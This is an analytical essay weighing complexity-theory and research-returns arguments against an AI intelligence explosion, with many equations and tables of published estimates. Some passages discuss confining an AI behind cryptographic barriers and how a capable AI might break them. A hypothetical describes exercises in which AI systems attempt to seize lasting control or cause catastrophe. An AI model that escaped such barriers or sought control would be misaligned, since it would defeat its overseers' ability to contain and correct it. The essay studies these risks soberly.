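AI also helped overturn a more modest conjecture in October. It takes about n² steps to check whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and for decades theorists conjectured that no method could do substantially better. Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, with a crucial idea from an Anthropic model, reduced the number of steps to n^1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting any extra work the new method involves.

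In the same month, AI produced results that strengthened the critics' theoretical case on approximation and weakened it on exact solutions. Neither change has had a direct practical effect. Aaronson said in October that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results, though he expected mathematicians to find uses for the ideas once they understood them.

### P versus NP is still open

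On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities defined on a square table of numbers with n rows, the permanent and the determinant. Choosing one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiplying them together gives a product. The permanent is the sum of these products over every possible choice. The determinant is the same sum, except that you subtract half of the products instead of adding them.

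A table with 20 rows allows more than two billion billion choices, but a shortcut computes the determinant in a polynomial number of steps. The new theorem shows that the permanent has no such shortcut, at least among methods that use only addition and multiplication.

The size of the proven limit matters as much as its existence. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound as 2 to the power of (log n)^(4/3), up to a constant in the exponent. If that constant is 1, the bound for a table with 256 rows is 256², or 65,536 operations, while the best known methods need about 2²⁵⁶. The bound eventually exceeds every polynomial as the table grows, but it rules out very little at practical sizes.

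The proof doesn't settle P versus NP either. Fortnow explains that methods limited to addition and multiplication could be much weaker than ordinary computers, and that the proof doesn't show how to handle the full power of computation. On 3 December he wrote that he didn't expect a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine".

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) is more open to a quick resolution and says a proof could come within weeks or years. He lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result.

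Whether P equals NP may matter less to the dispute about AI than either side supposes. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. Existing programs and neural networks could also work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP.

### Most of the benefits of P = NP?

Fortnow thinks this second possibility is close to the world we live in, which he calls Optiland. He argued in 2022 that advances in computing were bringing most of the benefits of P = NP while leaving cryptography intact. At the time he thought AI was a long way from being able to take one of his papers, fill in the missing details and verify the proofs, but less than five years later it was finding the proofs itself. In November 2026 he asked what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they couldn't already do without it.

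A practical algorithm for NP-hard problems would, for example, solve the other 90% of OpenAI's problems, or at least all those that have reasonably short proofs. It would also have quickly proved that the Swedish tour was the shortest. Fortnow himself wrote in December that such an algorithm would help to cure diseases, and that AI provides only "some of that". His view that AI has delivered "most" of the benefits is plausible for everyday planning and design, where a good answer is enough, but it seems too strong for mathematics, and nobody has measured the actual share.

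### Ciphers as barriers

In Fortnow's account, cryptography was the one area where hard problems would stay hard. In June he wrote that our codes "remain unbreakable". In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that tests of unreleased models at each company had turned up weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the mathematics behind these methods is itself at fault, the weaknesses have always existed.

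The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Ciphers should be the best case for hardness as a barrier, since their designers choose the problem and pick instances they expect to be hard. But confidence in them rested on decades of failed attacks by people. Those failures are weaker evidence that a cipher would withstand an AI, especially after a model solved about a tenth of a long list of problems that people had also failed to solve.

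This is a serious difficulty for Adams's suggestion that people could confine an AI behind hard problems. The new theorems don't help, because they concern worst-case hardness and a barrier needs average-case hardness. Developers can use AI to attack a barrier before they rely on it, and OpenAI and Anthropic describe repeated attempts of this kind as the way to build trust in a system. But the most capable AI is the one that most needs confining, and there may be no equally capable system to test its barrier.

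Such barriers can still be useful. Developers could require an AI to get past several locks based on unrelated mathematics, so that one discovery wouldn't open them all. A few protections don't depend on hardness. If you encrypt a message with a random key as long as the message and never reuse the key, no amount of computing will recover the contents without it. Such keys are inconvenient, though, because both parties have to share them in advance and keep them secret.

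### Which kinds of hardness have predicted failure

Of the hardness results, undecidability has best predicted what AI fails to do. The nth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n internal states can take before it stops, leaving out the machines that run forever. No program can compute this number for every n. A decade ago, Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the standard axioms of mathematics can't determine the 8,000th Busy Beaver number. In October 2026, a rapid series of AI-assisted improvements brought that down to the 230th. AI has helped to locate the limit much more precisely, but it can't get past it. However, few useful tasks, and no obvious plan for taking control, would require an AI to compute such numbers, which weakens this as an argument for safety.

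A proven limit on something that AI does need may still leave a lot of room for improvement. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). The standard method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n tables. In October OpenAI's AI found a method in which the number of operations grows as n^2.25, and in November it proved that this number can't grow more slowly in any method that uses only ordinary arithmetic. Computational Complexity gives the exact limit as n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For tables with 10,000 rows, that is about 500 million, compared with a trillion for the standard method. The theorem therefore allows a 2,000-fold reduction, although methods of this kind usually have so much overhead that nobody uses them.

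For problems that a computer can solve in principle, hardness has been a good guide to what AI fails to do when an easier problem can't be substituted for the original. A key that is 99% correct is generally no use for reading an encrypted message. Proving that the Swedish tour was optimal required ruling out every shorter route. KataGo failed when its opponent could choose which positions to steer it into. Even here the evidence is mixed, because some of the ciphers turned out to be weaker than people thought.

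Worst-case hardness has predicted very little about how AI performs on tasks where a good answer is enough or where it only has to outperform people. Go, protein structure prediction and hundreds of open mathematical problems belong to families that are hard in general, but AI succeeded on them by exploiting the structure of the particular cases, much as Gwern expected. People's past failures to solve a problem have also been a poor guide to whether AI would fail at it.

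Most AI research is closer to these tasks than to breaking a cipher. A company only needs a model that does better than its last one, and it can abandon any design that proves too difficult. NP-hardness is therefore weak evidence that self-improvement will stall. Each improvement may still take much more work than the last, but testing that requires data on research productivity, which these theorems don't provide.

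## How quickly does AI research get harder as AI improves?

Critics and proponents mostly agree that AI research gets harder as it progresses, but they disagree about whether its difficulty grows faster than AI's ability to do it. The answer depends on the returns to research (r), which people have tried to estimate from the history of AI.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. If those doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and then about 1.1, and progress is speeding up. Research gets harder in both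 cases, but progress slows down only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last.

### From difficulty to speed

Let A be an AI's ability to do research, measured by how much research it gets done per day on fixed hardware. Suppose that reaching ability A takes a total amount of research, E, that grows as a power of A:

E = c × A^k

Here c is a constant and k measures how steeply the difficulty rises. In Naam's N² problem, k is 2. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so the total grows at a rate proportional to A:

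dE/dt = s × A

where s is another constant. According to the first equation, E also grows at the rate ckA^(k−1) × dA/dt. Setting the two rates equal gives

dA/dt = (s/ck) × A^(2−k).

The percentage growth rate is this divided by A, so it is proportional to A^(1−k). If k is below 1, the percentage rate rises as A rises, and growth is explosive. If k is 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If k is above 1, the rate falls as A rises, so growth is slower than exponential. When k is 2, for example, ability grows linearly.

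If total research doubles, A rises by a factor of 2^(1/k), which is 1/k doublings. So r = 1/k, which is 0.5 for an N² problem.

Each doubling of A takes 2^k times as much research as the last, but the AI doing it is twice as able, so it takes 2^(k−1) times as long. Here is what that implies if the first doubling takes a month:

| k | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a 1,024-fold gain |
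|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 7% longer | 14 months |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 41% longer | 6 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | Twice as long | 85 years |

Growth slows in the last three rows but never stops. Naam also considered exponential difficulty. In that case, r falls towards zero as A rises, and ability grows roughly with the logarithm of time, still without an upper limit.

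Even if growth slows over time, it can be fast at first. On the N² assumption, an AI whose first doubling took a month would be 13 times as capable after a year. Eth and Davidson work through an example with an r of 0.7, where successive doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a gain of about 30-fold in under a year. They think the capacity of leading AI systems was already growing roughly this fast, once you include better hardware and higher spending. But the systems in their example could already do all AI research. So an r below 1 would rule out accelerating growth, but the growth within a year could still be dangerous.

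Whether the first doubling would take a month is a separate question. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software doubled about every six months. They guessed that a fully automated workforce might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

### Why Naam's version stops

In Naam's corrected calculation, intelligence levels off at twice that of the first AI, even though k is the same. This happens because the calculation also assumes that work doesn't accumulate. Each AI designs its successor from scratch and gets the same amount of time to do it.

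Suppose a human team did one unit of work to produce an AI with an intelligence of 2. On an N² problem, designing an AI with an intelligence of 4 takes four units. That AI can do exactly four units in the time allowed, so it can only reproduce its own design, and progress stops. If it can build on the work behind its own design, however, four of the 6.25 units needed for an intelligence of 5 are already done, and it could do the other 2.25 in a little over half the time allowed.

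The cumulative version is closer to how AI companies operate. They may train a major new model from scratch, but they keep the code, data and methods from the last one. Naam's N² assumption is therefore an argument that growth would slow, and he would need another argument for a ceiling.

### Felten's argument from chess

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a related argument in January 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He looked at chess programs since the 1980s. Computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings rose in an almost straight line for more than 30 years.

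If designing machines is like this, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence bring only linear gains in its ability to design other machines. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so after time T it is roughly proportional to T log T. That is only slightly faster than linear growth. Between T = 100 and T = 1,000, T log T rises 15-fold, compared with tenfold for a straight line. Felten's analogy therefore gives almost the same forecast as an N² problem.

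He said nobody could be sure that machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible. He concluded that proponents have to explain why it doesn't. That is a fair reply to Good, who wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The argument depends on Elo being the right measure of output, which there is good reason to doubt. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so the same history would suggest exponential growth if a machine's design ability corresponded to its odds of winning instead of its rating.

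The feedback loop depends on how much research a better machine could do, which neither the odds nor the rating measures. A more relevant measure is efficiency, meaning how much less computing a program needs to play at a fixed standard. If the software needs half as much, the same hardware can run twice as many copies. A table of published estimates in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives computer chess an r of about 0.83, measured in a similar way, with a range from 0.53 to 1.12. The central figure is below 1, which gives critics some support, but it implies a k of 1.2, well below 2.

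Efficiency is also an imperfect measure, because running more copies of a model isn't the same as running a better one. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would contribute very little to AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that nobody knows whether making a researcher twice as smart is worth as much as hiring a second one. If it is worth more, r is higher than the efficiency figures suggest. But intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, in which case using it as the measure of output would lower r.

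The choice of measure also undermines a more recent version of the critics' argument. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) compares research and development spending with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Annual spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the annual gain in scores fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The paper presents this as a refutation of the intelligence-explosion argument. But no model can score more than 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. For example, a model that improves from 90% to 95% gains only five points but makes half as many errors.

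The paper also says, mistakenly, that an explosion would require each improvement to take less effort than the last. The effort needed can rise by up to 100% with each doubling without slowing the loop. If r is 1.5, for example, each doubling takes 59% more research than the last, and growth still accelerates.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. If software efficiency doubles three times while cumulative research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

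Researchers usually measure software quality by how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, the research group Epoch AI found that the computing needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range from 5 to 14 months. Research effort is harder to measure, so Ho and Whitfill count the papers published in each field.

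| Field | r | Range | Implied k | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that satisfy logical formulas | 3.5 | | 0.29 | Eth and Davidson |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 | Tadepalli |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | | 0.63 | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | 0.91 | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.20 | Tadepalli |

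The highest figure is for programs that solve an NP-hard problem, which have apparently become about 11 times as efficient with each doubling of research. Eth and Davidson don't consider this figure very relevant to advanced AI, but it is relevant to the complexity objection because a problem can be intractable in general even while research greatly improves the methods for solving it.

The central estimates are all above 0.5, the value for an N² problem, but they all rest on weak data. Paper counts leave out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique used in language models that came largely from computer vision. Including academic research more fully would probably raise the estimates, because it has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress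 was steady.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI research were fully automated, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and there were no other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

r can't stay that high forever. It has to reach zero at the physical limits of what fixed hardware can do, and nobody knows how soon it would start to fall. Like Chalmers, Eth and Davidson doubt that those limits are only slightly above human ability. That is plausible, but the estimates of r don't test it.

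A high r also isn't enough to cause an explosion. Davidson estimated that r has been about 7 for computer hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though he may have overestimated both. Values that high would cause an explosion if chips did the research. Chip progress has never exploded because people did most of the design work, and a better chip doesn't create more engineers. Intel's history, which Naam used as evidence of a slow loop, is therefore weak evidence about a loop in which AI supplies the labour.

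### Can more thinking replace more computing power?

All the estimates for AI come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. Researchers use computing power to run experiments, so some of the progress attributed to their effort may have come from more hardware. Each new scale may also have made some discoveries easy, and these would run out if hardware stopped growing. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r was between 1 and 4, after raising the historical figures to allow for improvements that those figures miss. Assuming fixed hardware, they lowered it to between 0.5 and 2. Naam's N² assumption is at the bottom of that range.

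Ho and Whitfill tried to measure the effect of computing power directly. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled. Ho and Whitfill inferred from how AI companies divide their research budgets that computing power contributes about two-thirds of research effort and labour about one-third. On those assumptions, doubling labour with computing power fixed raises research effort by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26. The key figure for an explosion then falls to a third of the original r, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models, and is below 1 in every field they studied.

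This is probably the best quantitative argument critics have, and it doesn't use complexity theory. It still allows a large one-off gain, since a workforce a thousand times bigger would speed research up tenfold. It also assumes that labour and computing power can replace each other to a moderate degree, which may not be true.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested that assumption with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so if companies can easily use it in place of people, they should have bought much more of it per employee. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, abundant AI labour could make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below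 1, computing power limits research effort however much labour is added.

The main version of the analysis gives an elasticity of 2.58, so when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6% more computing per employee. In that case, an explosion is possible if r is above 1.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Those models grew so fast that such experiments became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as AI improved. In that case, even a fixed number of human researchers could cause an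 explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Their data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had a single report that OpenAI used a third as much computing for research as for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This is especially a problem for the second version, where a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They say their results hold up when they vary the method. But when they calculate the price of computing differently, the first version gives 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, though the margin of error includes 1.

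A lot depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of its 2023 model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If researchers can work at a thousandth of full scale, they can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same computing power. But this is a fixed gain, and Whitfill and Wu note that it doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Eth and Davidson suggest other ways to save computing power, such as finding bugs before an experiment starts and stopping it as soon as the result is clear. They also point out that some improvements, such as better prompts and tools for existing models, need few large experiments.

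Training takes time as well as computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the longest runs now take three months or more, so a company that trained each model from scratch could produce only about four generations a year. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient methods can shorten training. If efficiency improved 30-fold, a company could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold improvement to make it more capable. They expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. That seems right if efficiency keeps improving quickly, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much such workarounds can help.

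### When AI can do only some of the research

The derivation above assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, drops that assumption. He distinguishes AI's efficiency, the amount of research it gets out of each unit of computing on the tasks it can do, from its capability, the share of research tasks it can do. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing is spread over more and more tasks.

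He combined four estimates of AI software efficiency and found that it grows about 2.5-fold each year, while the research workforce grows about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, just above the threshold, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

For capability, he started from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, and attributed a little under half of the trend to better software. This gives a return of 3.45, well above 1, but the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. He based the 60% on only 96 tasks and assumed that longer tasks follow the same pattern, so the figure may not hold for research projects that take years.

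When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random within their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases. He says this figure isn't a probability, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, so it can't show whether those bottlenecks would prevent an explosion.

His more useful result is that knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

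### Why measured acceleration doesn't yet give r

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much research their systems do. The most detailed are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). Between March and October, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

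People still come up with most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that when researchers named central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, they credited all of them to people. Some said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

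These figures are good evidence that AI is doing more of the work. But to calculate r, you need to know how fast research effort grew and how fast AI's research ability grew as a result, and a completion rate measures neither. OpenAI also warns that part of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

Other figures come closer to measuring effort and results. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, says that agent use rose from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, counting eight hours of continuous running as a workday. It also says that leading models' capabilities have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of an Epoch AI index. Epoch AI's own figure, for a period starting in late 2024, was 14 points a year.

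These figures don't show that 11 times as much AI labour made progress only 17% faster. Most of the increase in agent use came after May 2026, when the period covered by the index was already well under way. An agent may achieve much more or much less in eight hours than a researcher does in a day. Index points, like Elo points, also don't measure how much more research a model can do.

OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that they had more computing power by then as well as more help from Codex. Computing power seems to be scarcer than staff. When OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

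Even a perfect measurement of how much AI has sped up research wouldn't be enough to determine r. In the equations above, tripling research effort at a given level of ability triples the pace of progress whatever the value of k. The value of k affects the pace only later, as research continues and discoveries become harder or easier to make. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled therefore fits an r of 0.5 as well as an r of 2. To use the estimate as evidence about r, someone would also need to know how much research effort had grown and follow both figures over several generations of models.

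Companies have much of the data needed to estimate r. Chan and colleagues say the estimate requires knowing how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and the computing that runs AI researchers. Anthropic has sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far each is automated, but Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings because the company published only totals. Ho and Whitfill also suggest experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. Such experiments could separate the contributions of labour and computing power, which can't be separated in the historical data because both grew together.

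## What a rigorous version of the objection would need to show

A good estimate of r would help to show whether self-improvement is likely to accelerate, but not how dangerous the resulting AI would be. Gwern ends his essay by describing what it would take to get from limits on computing to limits on AI. Someone would have to work out how much more capable better algorithms make an AI, how those capabilities affect its performance on many tasks and its access to further resources, and what economic, military or social consequences follow. Critics have supplied only parts of this chain. A complete version would have to meet seven requirements, although some conclusions need fewer:

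| Requirement | To refute an explosion | To refute existential risk | To lower a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the task that AI actually faces | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 2. Show that typical cases are hard, even for good-enough answers | Needed | Needed | Some evidence is enough |
| 3. Use real constants and available hardware | Needed | Needed | Can be dropped |
| 4. Show that improvement slows soon after human level | Needed | Not needed if the ceiling is low enough | Some evidence is enough |
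| 5. Show that the ceiling lies below dangerous ability | Not needed | Needed | Can be dropped |
| 6. Cover dangers that need no explosion | Not needed | Needed | Can be dropped |
| 7. Allow for errors in the argument itself | Needed | Needed | Needed |

### From a hard problem to a slow loop

The task shown to be hard has to be the research that AI developers actually do, because a general class of problems can be hard even if the useful ones are easy. Guerzhoy found this gap in the learning theorem. But a definition that covers only routine work would also be misleading. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord distinguishes hill-climbing, a long series of small improvements, from rare creative ideas such as connectionism, which builds AI from networks of simple units. He thinks current models may manage hill-climbing but haven't shown that they can produce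 such ideas. A critic could argue that only the rare ideas are hard enough to stop the loop, but would then have to show that progress depends on them.

Next, the critic has to show that typical problems of this kind are hard even when a modest improvement will do. A proof would need an exact mathematical description of the problems, which nobody has for AI research. Guerzhoy suggests that when a mathematical proof isn't possible for lack of such a description, researchers could perhaps test the claim empirically. For AI research, the test might go as follows:

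1. Draw a random sample of the problems a company plans to work on, before anyone tries them.
2. Record how much work it takes to find an improvement worth adopting, including the work on problems that people or AI systems abandon.
3. Repeat this with each new generation of AI.

Choosing the sample in advance stops critics from counting only failures and proponents from counting only successes. But unlike a theorem, which covers every possible method, a measurement covers only the methods tried so far.

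The critic also needs operation counts, because a growth rate alone doesn't show at what size a problem becomes too hard. Gwern quotes a joke attributed to the computer scientist Alan Perlis, that for every polynomial-time algorithm there is an exponential one he would rather run. For an input of size n = 1,000, a polynomial method that takes n¹⁰ steps needs 10³⁰ of them, while an exponential method that takes 2^(n/100) steps needs about a thousand. The critic has to find the size at which a problem needs more hardware than an AI could plausibly get, which could be far more than it has today.

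To show that growth is limited, a critic has to connect the difficulty of individual problems to the pace of improvement. Proponents already accept that ideas get harder to find, so the critic also has to show that r is below 1 if AI does all the research. Ord adds that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because faster growth later could make up for slow growth now. He still counts them as evidence, but a refutation would also need a reason to expect the slowdown to last.

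One possible reason is the generation time, which is how long each pass round the loop takes, such as designing and training a successor. Ord proves that ability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time falls towards zero, which he thinks very unlikely. But ability can still grow very fast without becoming infinite. If each generation takes three months and doubles the AI's ability, ability rises 4,096-fold in three years. The critic therefore also has to show that the gain per generation is limited, and that the limit takes effect soon after human level. A limit that takes effect only after a thousandfold gain would be too late to prevent an explosion.

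### From a slow loop to a safe world

To refute the argument for existential risk, a critic has to show that AI would never become capable enough to be dangerous, which is much harder than showing that its growth slows. Gwern compares this to a runaway train, which only has to escape its operators' control to be dangerous, not approach the speed of light.

The objection would need to show that the ceiling applies to everything AI systems can do together, including what many copies could achieve. It would also need to address speed, since Ord warns that a constant speed-up could be dangerous even if the growth curve kept its shape.

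Ord also lists several possible ceilings. The best possible neural network might fall far short of the best intelligence possible with the same computing power, and the best silicon chip might fall far short of the physical limits. Training data might leave out skills that people don't write down. Any of these could stop a particular kind of AI, but developers might then switch to another kind or collect the missing data. A critic has to say which ceiling would stop AI and why nobody could get around it.

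Some dangers don't depend on rapid improvement. Lermen imagines a future in which AI runs the military, the media, biological laboratories and almost every job. A commenter on his post suggests that dangerous but limited AI could come 20 years before AI with overwhelming capabilities, although people might use those years to learn how to control it. A critic can either deal with such cases or claim less. Ball claims less to some extent, saying his argument doesn't come close to countering every AI risk scenario.

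Finally, the conclusion has to hold even after the critic's final probability allows for mistakes in the argument. An assumption could turn out to be false. For example, a critic could have built a careful case on the exponential time hypothesis before AI refuted it in October 2026. Even when a theorem's assumptions hold, the theorem may not apply to the real world in the way the argument requires.

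A critic who only wants to lower a probability needs to show much less. Evidence lowers the probability of an intelligence explosion if it is more likely to turn up in a world without one. Suppose you put the chance of an explosion at 50%, then learn something that is three times as likely if no explosion is coming. Your estimate should fall to 25%. If you put the risk of catastrophe at 20% with an explosion and 5% without one, the overall risk falls from 12.5% to 8.75%. In this example, halving the chance of an explosion reduces the total risk by less than a third, because the other dangers remain.

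### How four versions of the objection score

| Requirement | Naam's scaling argument | The learning theorem | Ball's unpredictability argument | Thorstad's growth argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual task | No: relies on an analogy | No: covers far more than human behaviour | Partly: names obstacles, but no task AI can't do | Partly: most data come from other fields |
| Typical cases, good-enough answers | No | Partly: low standard, but arbitrary patterns | No: asks for exact predictions | Partly: uses records of real research |
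| Real constants and hardware | No | No | No | Partly: some measured rates |
| Slowdown soon after human level | Partly: depends on an assumed exponent | No | Not needed | Partly: strongest for very large gains |
| Ceiling below danger | No: leaves out copies | No | Partly: argues for one but doesn't locate it | No |
| Other dangers | Claims less | Claims less | Partly: accepts that misuse could be catastrophic | Partly: says what other risk arguments lack |
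| Errors in the argument | Partly: tries several exponents | No | Partly: says "highly unlikely", not impossible | Partly: doesn't claim impossibility |

Thorstad's argument is the strongest because it uses evidence about real research. He could strengthen it further by replacing his figures for drugs, crops and computer chips with figures for AI research. The simplest estimates of r wouldn't help him much, since several are above 1, but the estimates that account for scarce computing power might. Naam's argument has the clearest link to growth but lacks evidence for the exponent.

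The learning theorem would take the most work to repair, and repairing it would strengthen the objection least, because an AI doesn't have to resemble people to harm them. Ball argues directly about danger, so he doesn't need a theory of self-improvement, but he does need to identify a step that an AI couldn't complete or get round. He also advocates automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel. An AI with access to them would learn much faster, so he would have to show that the need for experiments would still hold it back.

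### A toy case that would succeed

The argument below would meet all seven requirements. Its findings and numbers are invented, except those in the two comparisons at the end.

In a hypothetical study, three leading AI companies open their research plans to critics, who draw 2,000 problems from them at random and measure how much work it takes to find improvements worth adopting. Each doubling of AI's research ability turns out to take 64 times as much research as the previous one. Theorists then prove that no method can do noticeably better on problems drawn this way, however capable the AI becomes.

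When AI first automates all AI research, it does as much work as 1,000 human experts, and its first doubling would take a month. Each later doubling takes 64 times as much research, but the AI does research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 32 times as long. To be generous to the proponents, the critics assume that the company immediately gets ten times as much hardware. The first four doublings then take 3 days, 3 months, 8.5 years and 273 years. After ten years, the AI gets about eight times as much research out of each chip and has ten times as many chips, so it does the work of about 80,000 experts, counting an AI that works as fast as ten experts as ten.

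Independent teams then run realistic exercises in which AI systems try to take lasting control. The systems can use any ability they have, including ones that no person has, but no attempt succeeds with less than a million experts' worth of AI. The teams also test whether 80,000 experts' worth could cause a catastrophe by making a pathogen, helping a human attacker or gradually taking over institutions that depend on it, and existing safeguards prevent this in every case.

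The critics put 95% trust in the whole argument. If it is sound, they put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.1%, and if it isn't, at 10%. The overall risk is

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

That is a large reduction from 10%, and most of what remains comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If each doubling took only four times as much research as the last, as on Naam's N² assumption, growth would still slow, but the AI would do the work of about 12 million experts after ten years. The size of the starting workforce matters even more. With the 20 million automated researchers that Chan and colleagues think one company could run, the AI would be far past the million-expert threshold before it improved itself at all. The critics' case against existential risk would then fail, even though they had refuted the explosion.

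### What proponents have to show

Those who say an explosion is likely should have to meet a similar standard. They need to show that AI can do all the important parts of research, including coming up with the central ideas that people still supply. They also need evidence that r would stay above 1 through many doublings, even if computing power grew slowly.

Economic models don't establish this by themselves. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, criticizes forecasts in which AI replaces all human labour. Output in these models depends only on things that an economy can keep accumulating, such as machines and AI workers. If doubling them more than doubles output, growth accelerates without limit, and if it less than doubles output, growth slows. The think tank argues that the predicted explosion follows trivially from which of these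 the modellers assume. The modellers know that the assumption is fragile but argue that doubling these inputs would more than double output.

Ord similarly argues that tiny differences near the dividing line lead to completely different futures, while measurements of AI ability are rough and noisy. An estimate of r just above 1 therefore can't show that an explosion is likely. The choice of measure also matters. METR's time horizon could become infinite if AI completed every task of the kind it covers without error, but that AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

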